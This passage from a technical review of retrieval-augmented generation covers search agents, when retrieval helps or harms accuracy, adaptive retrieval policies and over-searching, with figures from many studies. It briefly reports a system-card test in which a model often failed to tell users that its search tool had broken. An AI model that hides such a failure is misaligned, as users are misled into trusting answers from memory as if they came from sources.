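The full vectors for 1.9 billion passages would take up more than five terabytes of memory, so Lyu and colleagues searched compressed vectors first, then ranked the best candidates again with more precise vectors from a stronger encoder. With ten passages in the prompt, this second ranking raised the average score across their tests from 53.8% to 55.1%.

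Both ways of ranking have weaknesses. A keyword search for "Oasis" may return pages about deserts and miss a passage that mentions a "debut gig". Dense search copes better with different wording but often struggles with questions about particular people and places. In one example from *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (Shavarani and Sarkar, 2025), a model using ordinary retrieval was asked for the capital of Seine-Saint-Denis, a French department, and answered "Saint-Denis" or "Paris". When the system looked up the department's Wikipedia article instead, the opening lines supplied the right answer, Bobigny.

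### Models that search for themselves

One search is often not enough. For example, HotpotQA includes a question about how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the man who ruled Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. There may be no single page with the answer, and a good query about the mother requires her name, which isn't in the question.

A search agent is a model that uses a search tool repeatedly, reading the results and writing a new query for what is still missing, until it answers or gives up. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 830 questions designed to be hard to research. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and a search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. Human annotators had marked the documents that support each answer, about six per question.

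When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as a single query, the top five results from the best dense method contained 14.5% of the supporting documents, and those from BM25 contained 1.2%. GPT-5 found 79% of them by searching about 22 times per question with the same dense method.

An agent may not need an index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the same collection with ordinary terminal tools, as a programmer would search a folder of files.

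### Why retrieval should work

Shavarani and Sarkar describe retrieval as turning closed-book questions into ones whose answers can be extracted from documents. This should raise accuracy because the prompt contains information that the model lacked or couldn't recall. It should also make better prompts more useful, because the remaining errors are more likely to come from misreading the text or the request.

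The rise in accuracy is consistent with the theorem on rewording only if the source contains information about the answer, and a search must bring that information into the prompt for the model to benefit.

### Few-shot prompting with Google results

In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this idea with a large general-purpose model. They used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, without further training. For each question they took up to 20 pages from Google, split them into six-sentence paragraphs and kept the 50 most similar to the question. A prompt with 15 worked examples showed Gopher how to answer from a paragraph. Gopher wrote four answers for each paragraph, and a scoring rule picked one of the 200.

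The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The simple rule picks the answer to which Gopher gave the highest probability, and the better rule combines several probabilities, including how well the paragraph matches the question. The last column, calculated for this reference, gives the share of the gap between answering from memory and answering from the correct evidence that was closed by Google results under the better rule.

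| Test | Memory | Google, simple rule | Google, better rule | Correct evidence supplied | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 | 35 |
| HotpotQA | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 | 27 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 | 57 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 | 27 |

The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the other two conditions used the simple rule. Trying many paragraphs also made a large difference. When Gopher gave one answer per question, Google results raised its Natural Questions score only from 21.7% to 23.1%.

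Extra text can help even if nobody has checked that it is relevant. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023) added facts from a database to the prompt. On one test, random facts about the question's subject raised accuracy from 63.6% to 65.9% for the largest GPT-3 and from 40.8% to 51.2% for the 11-billion-parameter T0. Some of these facts may have included the answer, and others may have helped the model recall it. The full gain from retrieval over a prompt without passages therefore overstates the benefit of finding the right passage.

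### More computation, with and without search

Zhao and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus to test whether extra computation helps more when a model can search. With a search tool, more computation raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

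Longer thinking mostly changed how often models answered closed-book questions, but that doesn't explain the improvement with search. With search, GPT-5 mini attempted 58% of the questions with less computation and 61% with more, but the share of its attempts that were correct rose from 71% to 87%, by this reference's calculation from Zhao and colleagues' figures.

The extra computation probably also gave the model more information. When Chen and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high, its searches per question rose from about 2 to 24. The share of supporting documents it found rose from 17% to 49%, and its accuracy rose from 13% to 35%. A model with a search tool tends to search more when it thinks for longer, so these experiments don't show how much the extra thinking would help it read a fixed set of passages.

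### Scores from memory and with search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on one set of questions from memory and on a different set with a search tool. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models, in percent.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
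| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 |

The difference between the two columns reflects the different questions as well as the benefit of search. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues also kept only the memory questions that a set of open models found challenging. The range of scores across all 15 models is more informative. It was 16% to 76% from memory and 60% to 84% with search. GPT-5 mini recalled far less than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did slightly better with search, so a model evidently doesn't need to have memorised much to be good at looking things up.

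A fairer comparison gives the same model the same prompts with web browsing on and off. The system card for GPT-5, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in 2025, reports hallucination rates for both settings. The tests ask for long answers, and the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong. On FActScore, which asks for biographies, browsing cut the rate from 37.7% to 5.1% for o4-mini, from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3, and from 3.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5 with thinking.

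Browsing made much less difference on LongFact-Concepts, which asks about general ideas. The rate fell from 5.9% to 4.5% for o3 and from 1.1% to 0.7% for GPT-5 with thinking, but rose from 2.3% to 3.1% for o4-mini. We would expect this if retrieval mainly supplies particular facts about people, since models can explain widely discussed concepts fairly well from memory.

Search doesn't remove all errors in ordinary use either. In another OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5 with thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3. There is no matching chart with browsing off.

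OpenAI's more recent reports don't separate the effect of search from other improvements in accuracy. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged. These gains could come from better recall, better searching or more caution. Anthropic ran all three of its factual tests of Claude Mythos Preview without web search, according to the third-party summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, so those tests don't measure how much search would help.

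The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test in which a task calls for search but the search tool is broken. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's responses omitted the problem about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. Users who don't know that a search failed may trust an answer from memory as if it came from a source.

Automatic scores can also hide the benefit of retrieval. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Qwen2.5 scored 0.668 with passages from financial regulations and 0.657 without them. But the answers without passages misstated obligations and left out binding conditions. The scoring software compared each answer with the regulations, and vague answers scored well because they contained little that could contradict the regulations. Only the part of the score that measures how many of the relevant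 obligations an answer covers differed clearly between answers with and without passages.

### Does retrieval help less with reasoning?

If retrieval is the mirror image of chain of thought, it should do the most for recall and the least for reasoning.

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) gave models passages from a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters needed less than a tenth of that collection to beat the 13-billion-parameter version answering from memory. On MMLU, retrieval helped models of every size, but never enough for a smaller model to overtake a larger one. Results on a medical exam were mixed. Shao and colleagues suspected that these exams require more reasoning and that their collection contained too few suitable documents.

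Lyu and colleagues' results support the explanation about documents. Their collection is smaller but better selected, and includes textbooks and mathematical writing. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with no retrieved passages and with ten.

| Test | No retrieval (%) | Ten passages (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, humanities | 72.0 | 77.9 | +5.9 |
| MMLU, science and maths | 60.2 | 66.8 | +6.6 |
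| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 39.8 | 53.1 | +13.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 55.9 | +9.0 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | +3.3 |
| AGI Eval (school and law entrance exams) | 56.2 | 58.9 | +2.7 |

The gains on science and maths questions were at least as large as those on humanities questions. Retrieving three passages from educational text alone raised the MMLU Pro score to 47.4%, compared with 43.0% for the better of two copies of Wikipedia. Many of these exam questions test specialist facts as well as reasoning, so a textbook can supply facts the model lacks.

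The gain on MATH is more surprising, because a maths problem normally contains all the information needed to solve it. The retrieved passages probably helped by supplying methods as well as facts. Mathematical text alone raised the score to 52.7%, while Wikipedia alone left it between 46% and 49%. Lyu and colleagues removed passages that closely matched the test questions, but a similar problem with different numbers could have stayed in the collection and acted much like a worked example.

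Poor searching also explains some of the weak results on reasoning tasks. On StrategyQA, which requires reasoning, Gopher gained only 5 points from using Google but 19 points when it was given the correct evidence.

Retrieval therefore seems to help whenever the collection contains something useful that the model lacks and the search can find it. This happens more often with factual questions, but retrieval can also help on questions where better prompts help.

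### Passages not found and passages misread

A wrong answer after a search can mean that the system never found the right passage or that the model misread it. BrowseComp-Plus helps separate these two causes, because Chen and colleagues could also skip the search and give a model every supporting document.

| Model | Accuracy, BM25 (%) | Accuracy, dense search (%) | Supporting documents found, dense search (%) | Searches per question, dense search | Accuracy, all supporting documents supplied (%) |
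|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 21.7 | not reported |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 73.2 | 24.0 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 50.8 | 10.2 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 8.7 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 83.3 |

GPT-4.1 got 64.6% of the questions wrong when it had to search, but only 6.5% wrong when it was given all the supporting documents. Misreading good evidence can therefore explain only about a tenth of its errors with search. Annotators confirmed that the documents contained enough information to answer the questions in the remaining failures. Qwen3-32B got 16.7% wrong when given all the documents, but about 6 points of this came from documents that were too long to fit in its prompt.

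Some of GPT-4.1's remaining errors had causes other than missing documents. Irrelevant pages can distract the model in a real search, whereas this test supplied only relevant ones. Some documents were also cut off before the useful part. For 13.5% of the questions, no document contained the answer in its first 512 tokens. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

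Searching the open web could be even harder. Chen and colleagues started with 1,266 questions and kept the 830 for which o3 and human annotators could gather the evidence, which probably removed some of the hardest. Expanding the collection to 9.8 million documents lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy with dense search from 10.4% to 7.1%.

Search can also fail on easier questions, because finding the right article doesn't guarantee finding the sentence with the answer. By our reading of Shavarani and Sarkar's results, on a set of template questions about well-known subjects, the first 100 words of the subject's Wikipedia article contained the answer 52% of the time, and the first 1,000 words 70% of the time. On hand-written questions, the figures were only about 13% and 27%.

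In 2022, misreading the retrieved text was a much larger part of the problem. Lazaridou and colleagues collected 50 paragraphs for each Natural Questions item, and these contained the answer 85% of the time, but Gopher answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. Even with the correct evidence, it reached only 61.7%, although strict matching against the official answers probably understated its accuracy.

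Newer models still make mistakes in long answers. A model can find the right name in a passage and still add details that the passage doesn't support. One of the FACTS tests supplies a document and checks whether everything in a long response follows from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 15 models, passing 74% of the time, and o3 passed 36%.

### Do prompts help more once the passage is there?

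No study covered here properly tests the claim that retrieval makes better prompts more useful. A proper test would compare several prompts on the same questions, with and without retrieved passages, and check whether rewording the prompt helps more when the passages are present.

Some studies come close. *RAG-Stress* (2026) compares an instruction to follow the supplied passages with one that lets the model's own knowledge override them, but it uses only one prompt without passages. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) varies the query but uses one fixed instruction for answering from memory and another for answering from documents. Lazaridou and colleagues found that placing the question before the evidence gave consistently worse results than placing it after, but this choice doesn't arise in a closed-book prompt, which contains no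 evidence.

The closest thing to a test of whether better prompts help more with retrieval is a small experiment in *RealTime QA*. Adding the date hurt GPT-3 when it answered from memory but helped when it had news articles. This fits the argument, but the version with articles also dated the articles, which gave the model new information. *Ask Me Anything* offers weaker support. On the same kind of question, also with retrieved articles, rewording barely helped GPT-J and helped BLOOM only moderately.

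Even if the argument is right, better wording may add little with newer models. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when given the right documents and a plain prompt, so rewording the prompt could have added at most 6.5 percentage points. Prompts that lead a model to search better could help much more, because most of the errors arise before it has the right documents. But Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, despite an explicit instruction in its prompt to use the search tool.

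## When is retrieval worth it, and when does it make answers worse?

A search costs time and money, and it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on the chance r of finding a useful passage, the model's accuracy a with a useful passage, its accuracy b with a useless one, and its closed-book accuracy c. Retrieval pays when

ra + (1 − r)b − c > cost of a search / value of a correct answer

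The left-hand side is the expected gain in accuracy. If a search costs a tenth of what a correct answer is worth, it has to raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Suppose, using invented figures, that retrieval finds a useful passage 80% of the time, and that the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Expected accuracy with retrieval is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, or 76%. For a rare fact that the model gets right 30% of the time from memory, retrieval would raise accuracy by 46 percentage points. For a famous fact that it gets right 95% of the time from memory, retrieval would lower accuracy by 19 points.

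That second comparison is too harsh on retrieval, because a model that remembers a fact can often ignore a useless passage. With a = 0.98 and b = 0.8, accuracy with retrieval is 94.4%, which is still no improvement. Leaving cost aside, retrieval helps only if r exceeds (c − b)/(a − b). That threshold is 14% for the rare fact and 83% for the famous one, so a mediocre search engine is good enough only for the rare fact.

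The rule treats a wrong answer and a declined question as equally bad. For a question about a drug dose, for example, wrong answers would need a separate and much larger penalty.

### PopQA and the popularity threshold

*When Not to Trust Language Models* gave the first clear evidence of this trade-off. It compared GPT-3's answers to PopQA questions with and without the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph added to each question. Adding the paragraph turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The paragraph contained the correct answer for 88% of the first group, but for only 14% of the second.

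Retrieval helped most with little-known subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it. On popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better from memory.

The researchers therefore proposed adaptive retrieval, which searches only when the subject's Wikipedia page views fall below a threshold. They used development questions to set a separate threshold for each type of relationship. The best version combined retrieved passages with passages written by GPT-3 and scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. Adaptive retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because their memory was seldom more reliable than a search.

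Page views are very easy to check, but they are a crude guide to whether a question needs retrieval. They only work if the question has one identifiable subject, and even a popular subject can have obscure or recent facts. For example, a system that searches only when page views are low would probably not search for Oasis's 2027 tour dates, because the band is popular.

### Does retrieval still hurt newer models?

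Popularity still predicts what leading models can recall, as the WikiProfile results showed. But the harm from retrieval looks smaller than in 2022, at least when the search is easy. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on six sets of 500 questions. Always retrieving five passages raised the average word-overlap score from 0.401 to 0.467. On TriviaQA, where the models already did well from memory, it changed their scores by between −0.014 and +0.002. Retrieval significantly raised scores in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and test, and significantly lowered them in none. The search was easy because the passages came from collections of at most 18,000 documents, built from the tests' own material.

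A harder search can change the result completely. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave Qwen3 models the same questions with passages from either a small pool for each question, which usually contained the answer, or an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows percentages of about 2,000 questions, with five passages in the prompt.

| Questions and model | Source | Right from memory | Right with passages | Rescued | Spoiled |
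|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B | Small pools | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| TriviaQA, 32B | Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | Small pools | 23.7 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | Wikipedia | 23.7 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| Natural Questions, 32B | Wikipedia | 34.8 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

The larger model gained less from the Wikipedia passages, and on TriviaQA it lost 6.6 points, because it had more correct answers to lose. So retrieval can still make a fairly recent model's answers worse when the search is poor.

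The last two columns also show the most a system can gain by choosing when to search. A perfect chooser is right whenever either method is right, so its accuracy equals accuracy from memory plus the rescued share, or equivalently, accuracy with passages plus the spoiled share. It therefore beats the better of always searching and never searching by the smaller of the two shares. This gain is under 4 points with the small pools, so a system might as well search every time, but it is between 8 and 13 points with Wikipedia.

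### How passages mislead

A passage can be about the right subject without answering the question. If the question is which club Oasis first played in, an article might say only that the club was in Manchester. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false.

In one study, models declined fewer questions once the prompt contained passages. The share declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini may have declined everything without passages because it followed the prompt too strictly. Accuracy rose overall, but when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

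Declining every question with insufficient passages would be too cautious, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of them correctly. Some of these questions needed only a yes or no, and the model could fill the gap from memory for others. Joren and colleagues did better by combining a label for whether the passages were sufficient with the model's confidence in its answer. Among the questions the model attempted, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%.

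Retrieval can also turn a correct answer from memory into a wrong one. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, found that retrieved passages raised GPT-4's score on Natural Questions from 34.6% to 43.6% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 75.8% to 69.0%. They read the answers that had become wrong with retrieval and found that the model had often picked the wrong item out of a passage.

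A passage that states something false is harder for models to handle than one that lacks the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with five passages per question. Replacing two good passages with similar ones that lacked the answer lowered accuracy on attempted questions only from 56.9% to 54.9%. Another condition combined four passages that lacked the answer with one good passage whose answer had been changed to a plausible wrong one.

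Telling the models to decline when unsure worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a consistent result for questions that the passages only partly cover. When a passage is false, the model may have nothing to check it against, as with the planted errors in FutureBench.

### Searching when no answer exists

Some questions have no good answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without search on nearly 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about something unknown, rested on a false premise or left out necessary context. Each had answerable counterparts of similar length and subject. The models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

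Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly declined fewer of the unanswerable ones, 47.7% compared with 54.7% without search. The table shows percentages without and with search. The last column, calculated for this reference, leaves out Hermes3-3B, a small model whose rate of declining false-premise questions fell from 83% to 34%.

| Type | Unanswerable example | Answerable questions: correct | Unanswerable questions: declined | Declined, without Hermes3-3B |
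|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 football World Cup? | 40.7 → 60.2 | 65.0 → 60.4 | 63.1 → 63.5 |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8 → 65.3 | 69.6 → 60.7 | 67.8 → 64.1 |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8 → 80.6 | 27.7 → 22.0 | 27.1 → 23.2 |

One small model therefore accounts for most of the average harm. With search, the other eight declined unanswerable questions less often, by about 2.5 points, but gained nearly 13 points on answerable ones. Search did not change how often these eight declined questions whose answers are unknown. The bigger problem is that models rarely detect missing context, with or without search.

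The effect on cost was more consistent. Xie and colleagues measure it in tokens per correct response:

total cost / number of correct responses, where cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

A correct response here is either a right answer or a justified refusal. Search doubled the average from 382 to 765. Higher reasoning effort nearly tripled o4-mini's figure, from 517 to 1,492, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point. When more searches were allowed, o4-mini gained most from the first one and nothing after about the seventh.

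Models may keep searching because documents seldom mention that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that there was no answer. Models declined to answer at least 89% of the time when all the evidence indicated that there was no answer, but at most 20% of the time when it all seemed to support one.

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies on six of the models:

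| Remedy | Answerable: correct (%) | Unanswerable: declined (%) | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Tell the model it may decline | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Show examples of declining | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether an answer exists | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Add documents saying that there is no answer | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

Prompting the models with examples of declining to answer worked quite well. They declined 13 points more of the unanswerable questions and lost about 2 points on the answerable ones, though they still tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The extra documents did little, perhaps because the search tool ranked them poorly. Half the questions in this test are unanswerable. The share is probably far lower in ordinary use, so losing 2 points on answerable questions would matter more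 there.

### Deciding question by question

A system can also use the model's own uncertainty to decide when to search. One method samples several answers and searches if they disagree. Another uses the probabilities the model assigns to its words. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six tests. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

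| Policy | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 (0) | 63.6 (0) | 28.6 (0) |
| Always search once | 49.6 (1) | 61.0 (1) | 41.0 (1) |
| Search if sampled answers disagree | 51.2 (0.58) | 64.6 (0.22) | 41.0 (0.95) |
| Search if any word is very uncertain | 50.6 (0.73) | 65.0 (0.22) | 41.4 (0.99) |
| Trained classifier of question difficulty | 49.6 (0.98) | 62.8 (0.54) | 41.4 (2.34) |
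| Search during the answer when unsure (DRAGIN) | 48.0 (2.24) | 66.6 (2.06) | 43.0 (2.56) |

On the two single-fact tests, the simple measures did about as well as the elaborate ones and used far fewer searches. Choosing whether to search mattered little on HotpotQA because almost every question needed a search, and repeated searching helped more there. Most of these differences are small, and each point represents only five questions.

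Sampling also takes more model calls than the study suggests. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report about 1.6 calls per question for the agreement method on Natural Questions. That matches one initial answer per question plus a second answer for the 58% that needed a search, so the figure seems to leave out the extra samples.

Trying even one answer from memory before deciding whether to search takes time. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B took 107 milliseconds to answer a TriviaQA question from memory and 132 milliseconds to search Wikipedia and answer from one passage. At those speeds, a system that always tries memory first must skip more than 81% of searches (107/132) to be faster than one that always searches and reads one passage.

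Dong and colleagues had the model first give a trial answer without retrieval, and used the probability of that answer as the signal for whether to retrieve. They compared pairs of questions in which the first passage corrected a wrong answer to one and made a right answer to the other wrong. The model had been less confident about the question the passage helped in 63% to 74% of pairs. The signal was little better than chance at choosing between one passage and five. When the system was limited to one passage for every two questions, this method beat the best policy that ignored confidence by 1.0 to 7.5 points. When the comparison included the time taken to produce the trial answer, the method kept an advantage in only three of seven settings, all with Wikipedia passages and a high share of skipped searches.

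Developers of commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so Sah and colleagues asked each model to answer and state its confidence, and searched only if the confidence fell below a threshold. This scored 0.483, against 0.467 for always searching, and retrieved 20.4% fewer passages. But the extra call to the model raised total token use by 28.2%, so the method saves money only if searching is expensive compared with running the model.

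Better choices about which questions to search for may not explain the whole gain in accuracy. GPT-5.5 sent 98.5% of questions to search, so selection could have made little difference, yet its average score also rose by 0.016. That rise must have come mostly from other differences between the two procedures, or from chance. Searching for the same number of questions picked at random is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.459, although it doesn't reproduce the two-call procedure either.

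The models were also overconfident. GPT-5.5's stated confidence averaged 85%, but only 36% of its answers exactly matched the official ones. Strict matching exaggerates the gap, but the best confidence thresholds for GPT-5.5 and Gemini were still 100%, so the system should search whenever either model's stated confidence is lower than that.

Training can make a model's confidence much better calibrated. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that asking a model to evaluate its own answer barely reduced its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy), from 0.357 to 0.340, while reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.036. Confidence can still be unreliable on the errors that matter most. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), a model's ratings of its own answers were near chance at separating right from wrong on a test where the wrong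 answers were plausible from memory.

Developers can also train the decision to search directly. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, found that rewarding only correct answers made a small Qwen2.5 model search on practically every question within 50 training steps. A fixed penalty for each search made it avoid necessary searches too, and training collapsed. Their own method has the model attempt each training question several times with search off and on:

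1. If at least two attempts succeed without search, the method penalises every search on that question.
2. If attempts succeed only with search, it penalises only searches beyond the fewest that led to a correct answer.
3. Otherwise it applies no penalty.

These penalties affect only correct answers, and they start after the model has learned to use the search tool. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter model matched the most accurate rival at 74.0% while searching 0.56 times per question instead of 2.04. On PopQA, it scored 47.4% with about one search per question, whereas before training it scored 16.9% from memory. It still searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered without searching.

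Some commercial products decide well whether to search when the choice is easy. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked five products 200 questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from two days in November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about known facts. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions, but was right 38 of the 39 times it searched.

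The two successful models relied partly on wording to decide when to search. Of the news questions, 58% contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards successful searches and penalises missed ones, the two models scored about 0.84 on news questions with such a cue and under 0.6 on those without. The test also omits questions about old but obscure facts. Models often can't recall these facts, and the questions have no date words to prompt a search.

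### Finding out why an answer is wrong

Four tests can help show why a model gets a certain kind of question wrong. The sequence is this report's own suggestion and combines methods described above and in earlier sections. You first ask the model a set of typical questions whose answers you know, several times each, with search and thinking off. You then run the tests on the questions it usually gets wrong.

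1. **Supply the correct passage.** If the model still fails, it has misread the passage, misunderstood the request, or given an acceptable answer that the grader rejects. Clearer instructions are most likely to help here. If it repeats its earlier answer despite the passage, its memory may be overriding the text.
2. **Remove the passage and vary the wording.** Try a few versions, including one that states the date, but add no hints. If one version works on most attempts, the model probably has the fact and the original question was ambiguous or a poor cue. One lucky answer in ten doesn't show this.
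3. **Switch on thinking.** If the model now succeeds consistently, it probably had trouble recalling a stored fact, or the question needed some working out. If it still fails, the fact may be missing or just out of reach. For facts from a well-known page, having the model continue the text that leads up to the answer can help to separate these cases.
4. **Switch on search and save the results.** If the model answers correctly, it needed the outside source or a reminder. If it fails and no retrieved passage contains the answer, the search is at fault, or the question has no answer. If a passage does contain it, the model was probably distracted by the other text, since it could use the correct passage in the first test.

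The fourth test should also include the questions that the model originally got right, because only those can reveal answers that search spoils.

The same results supply the four values in the decision rule. Closed-book accuracy is c, the share of searches that return a useful passage is r, accuracy when the search returns such a passage is a, and accuracy when it doesn't is b. The value for a should come from the fourth test rather than the first, which supplies a cleaner passage than real searches usually return. All four values are best calculated separately for common, rare and changing facts, since a single average could hide a large gain on rare facts and a loss on common ones.

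Dong and colleagues used 400 labelled questions for a similar pilot. With that many, a measured spoil rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish their small pools from their Wikipedia index on TriviaQA.
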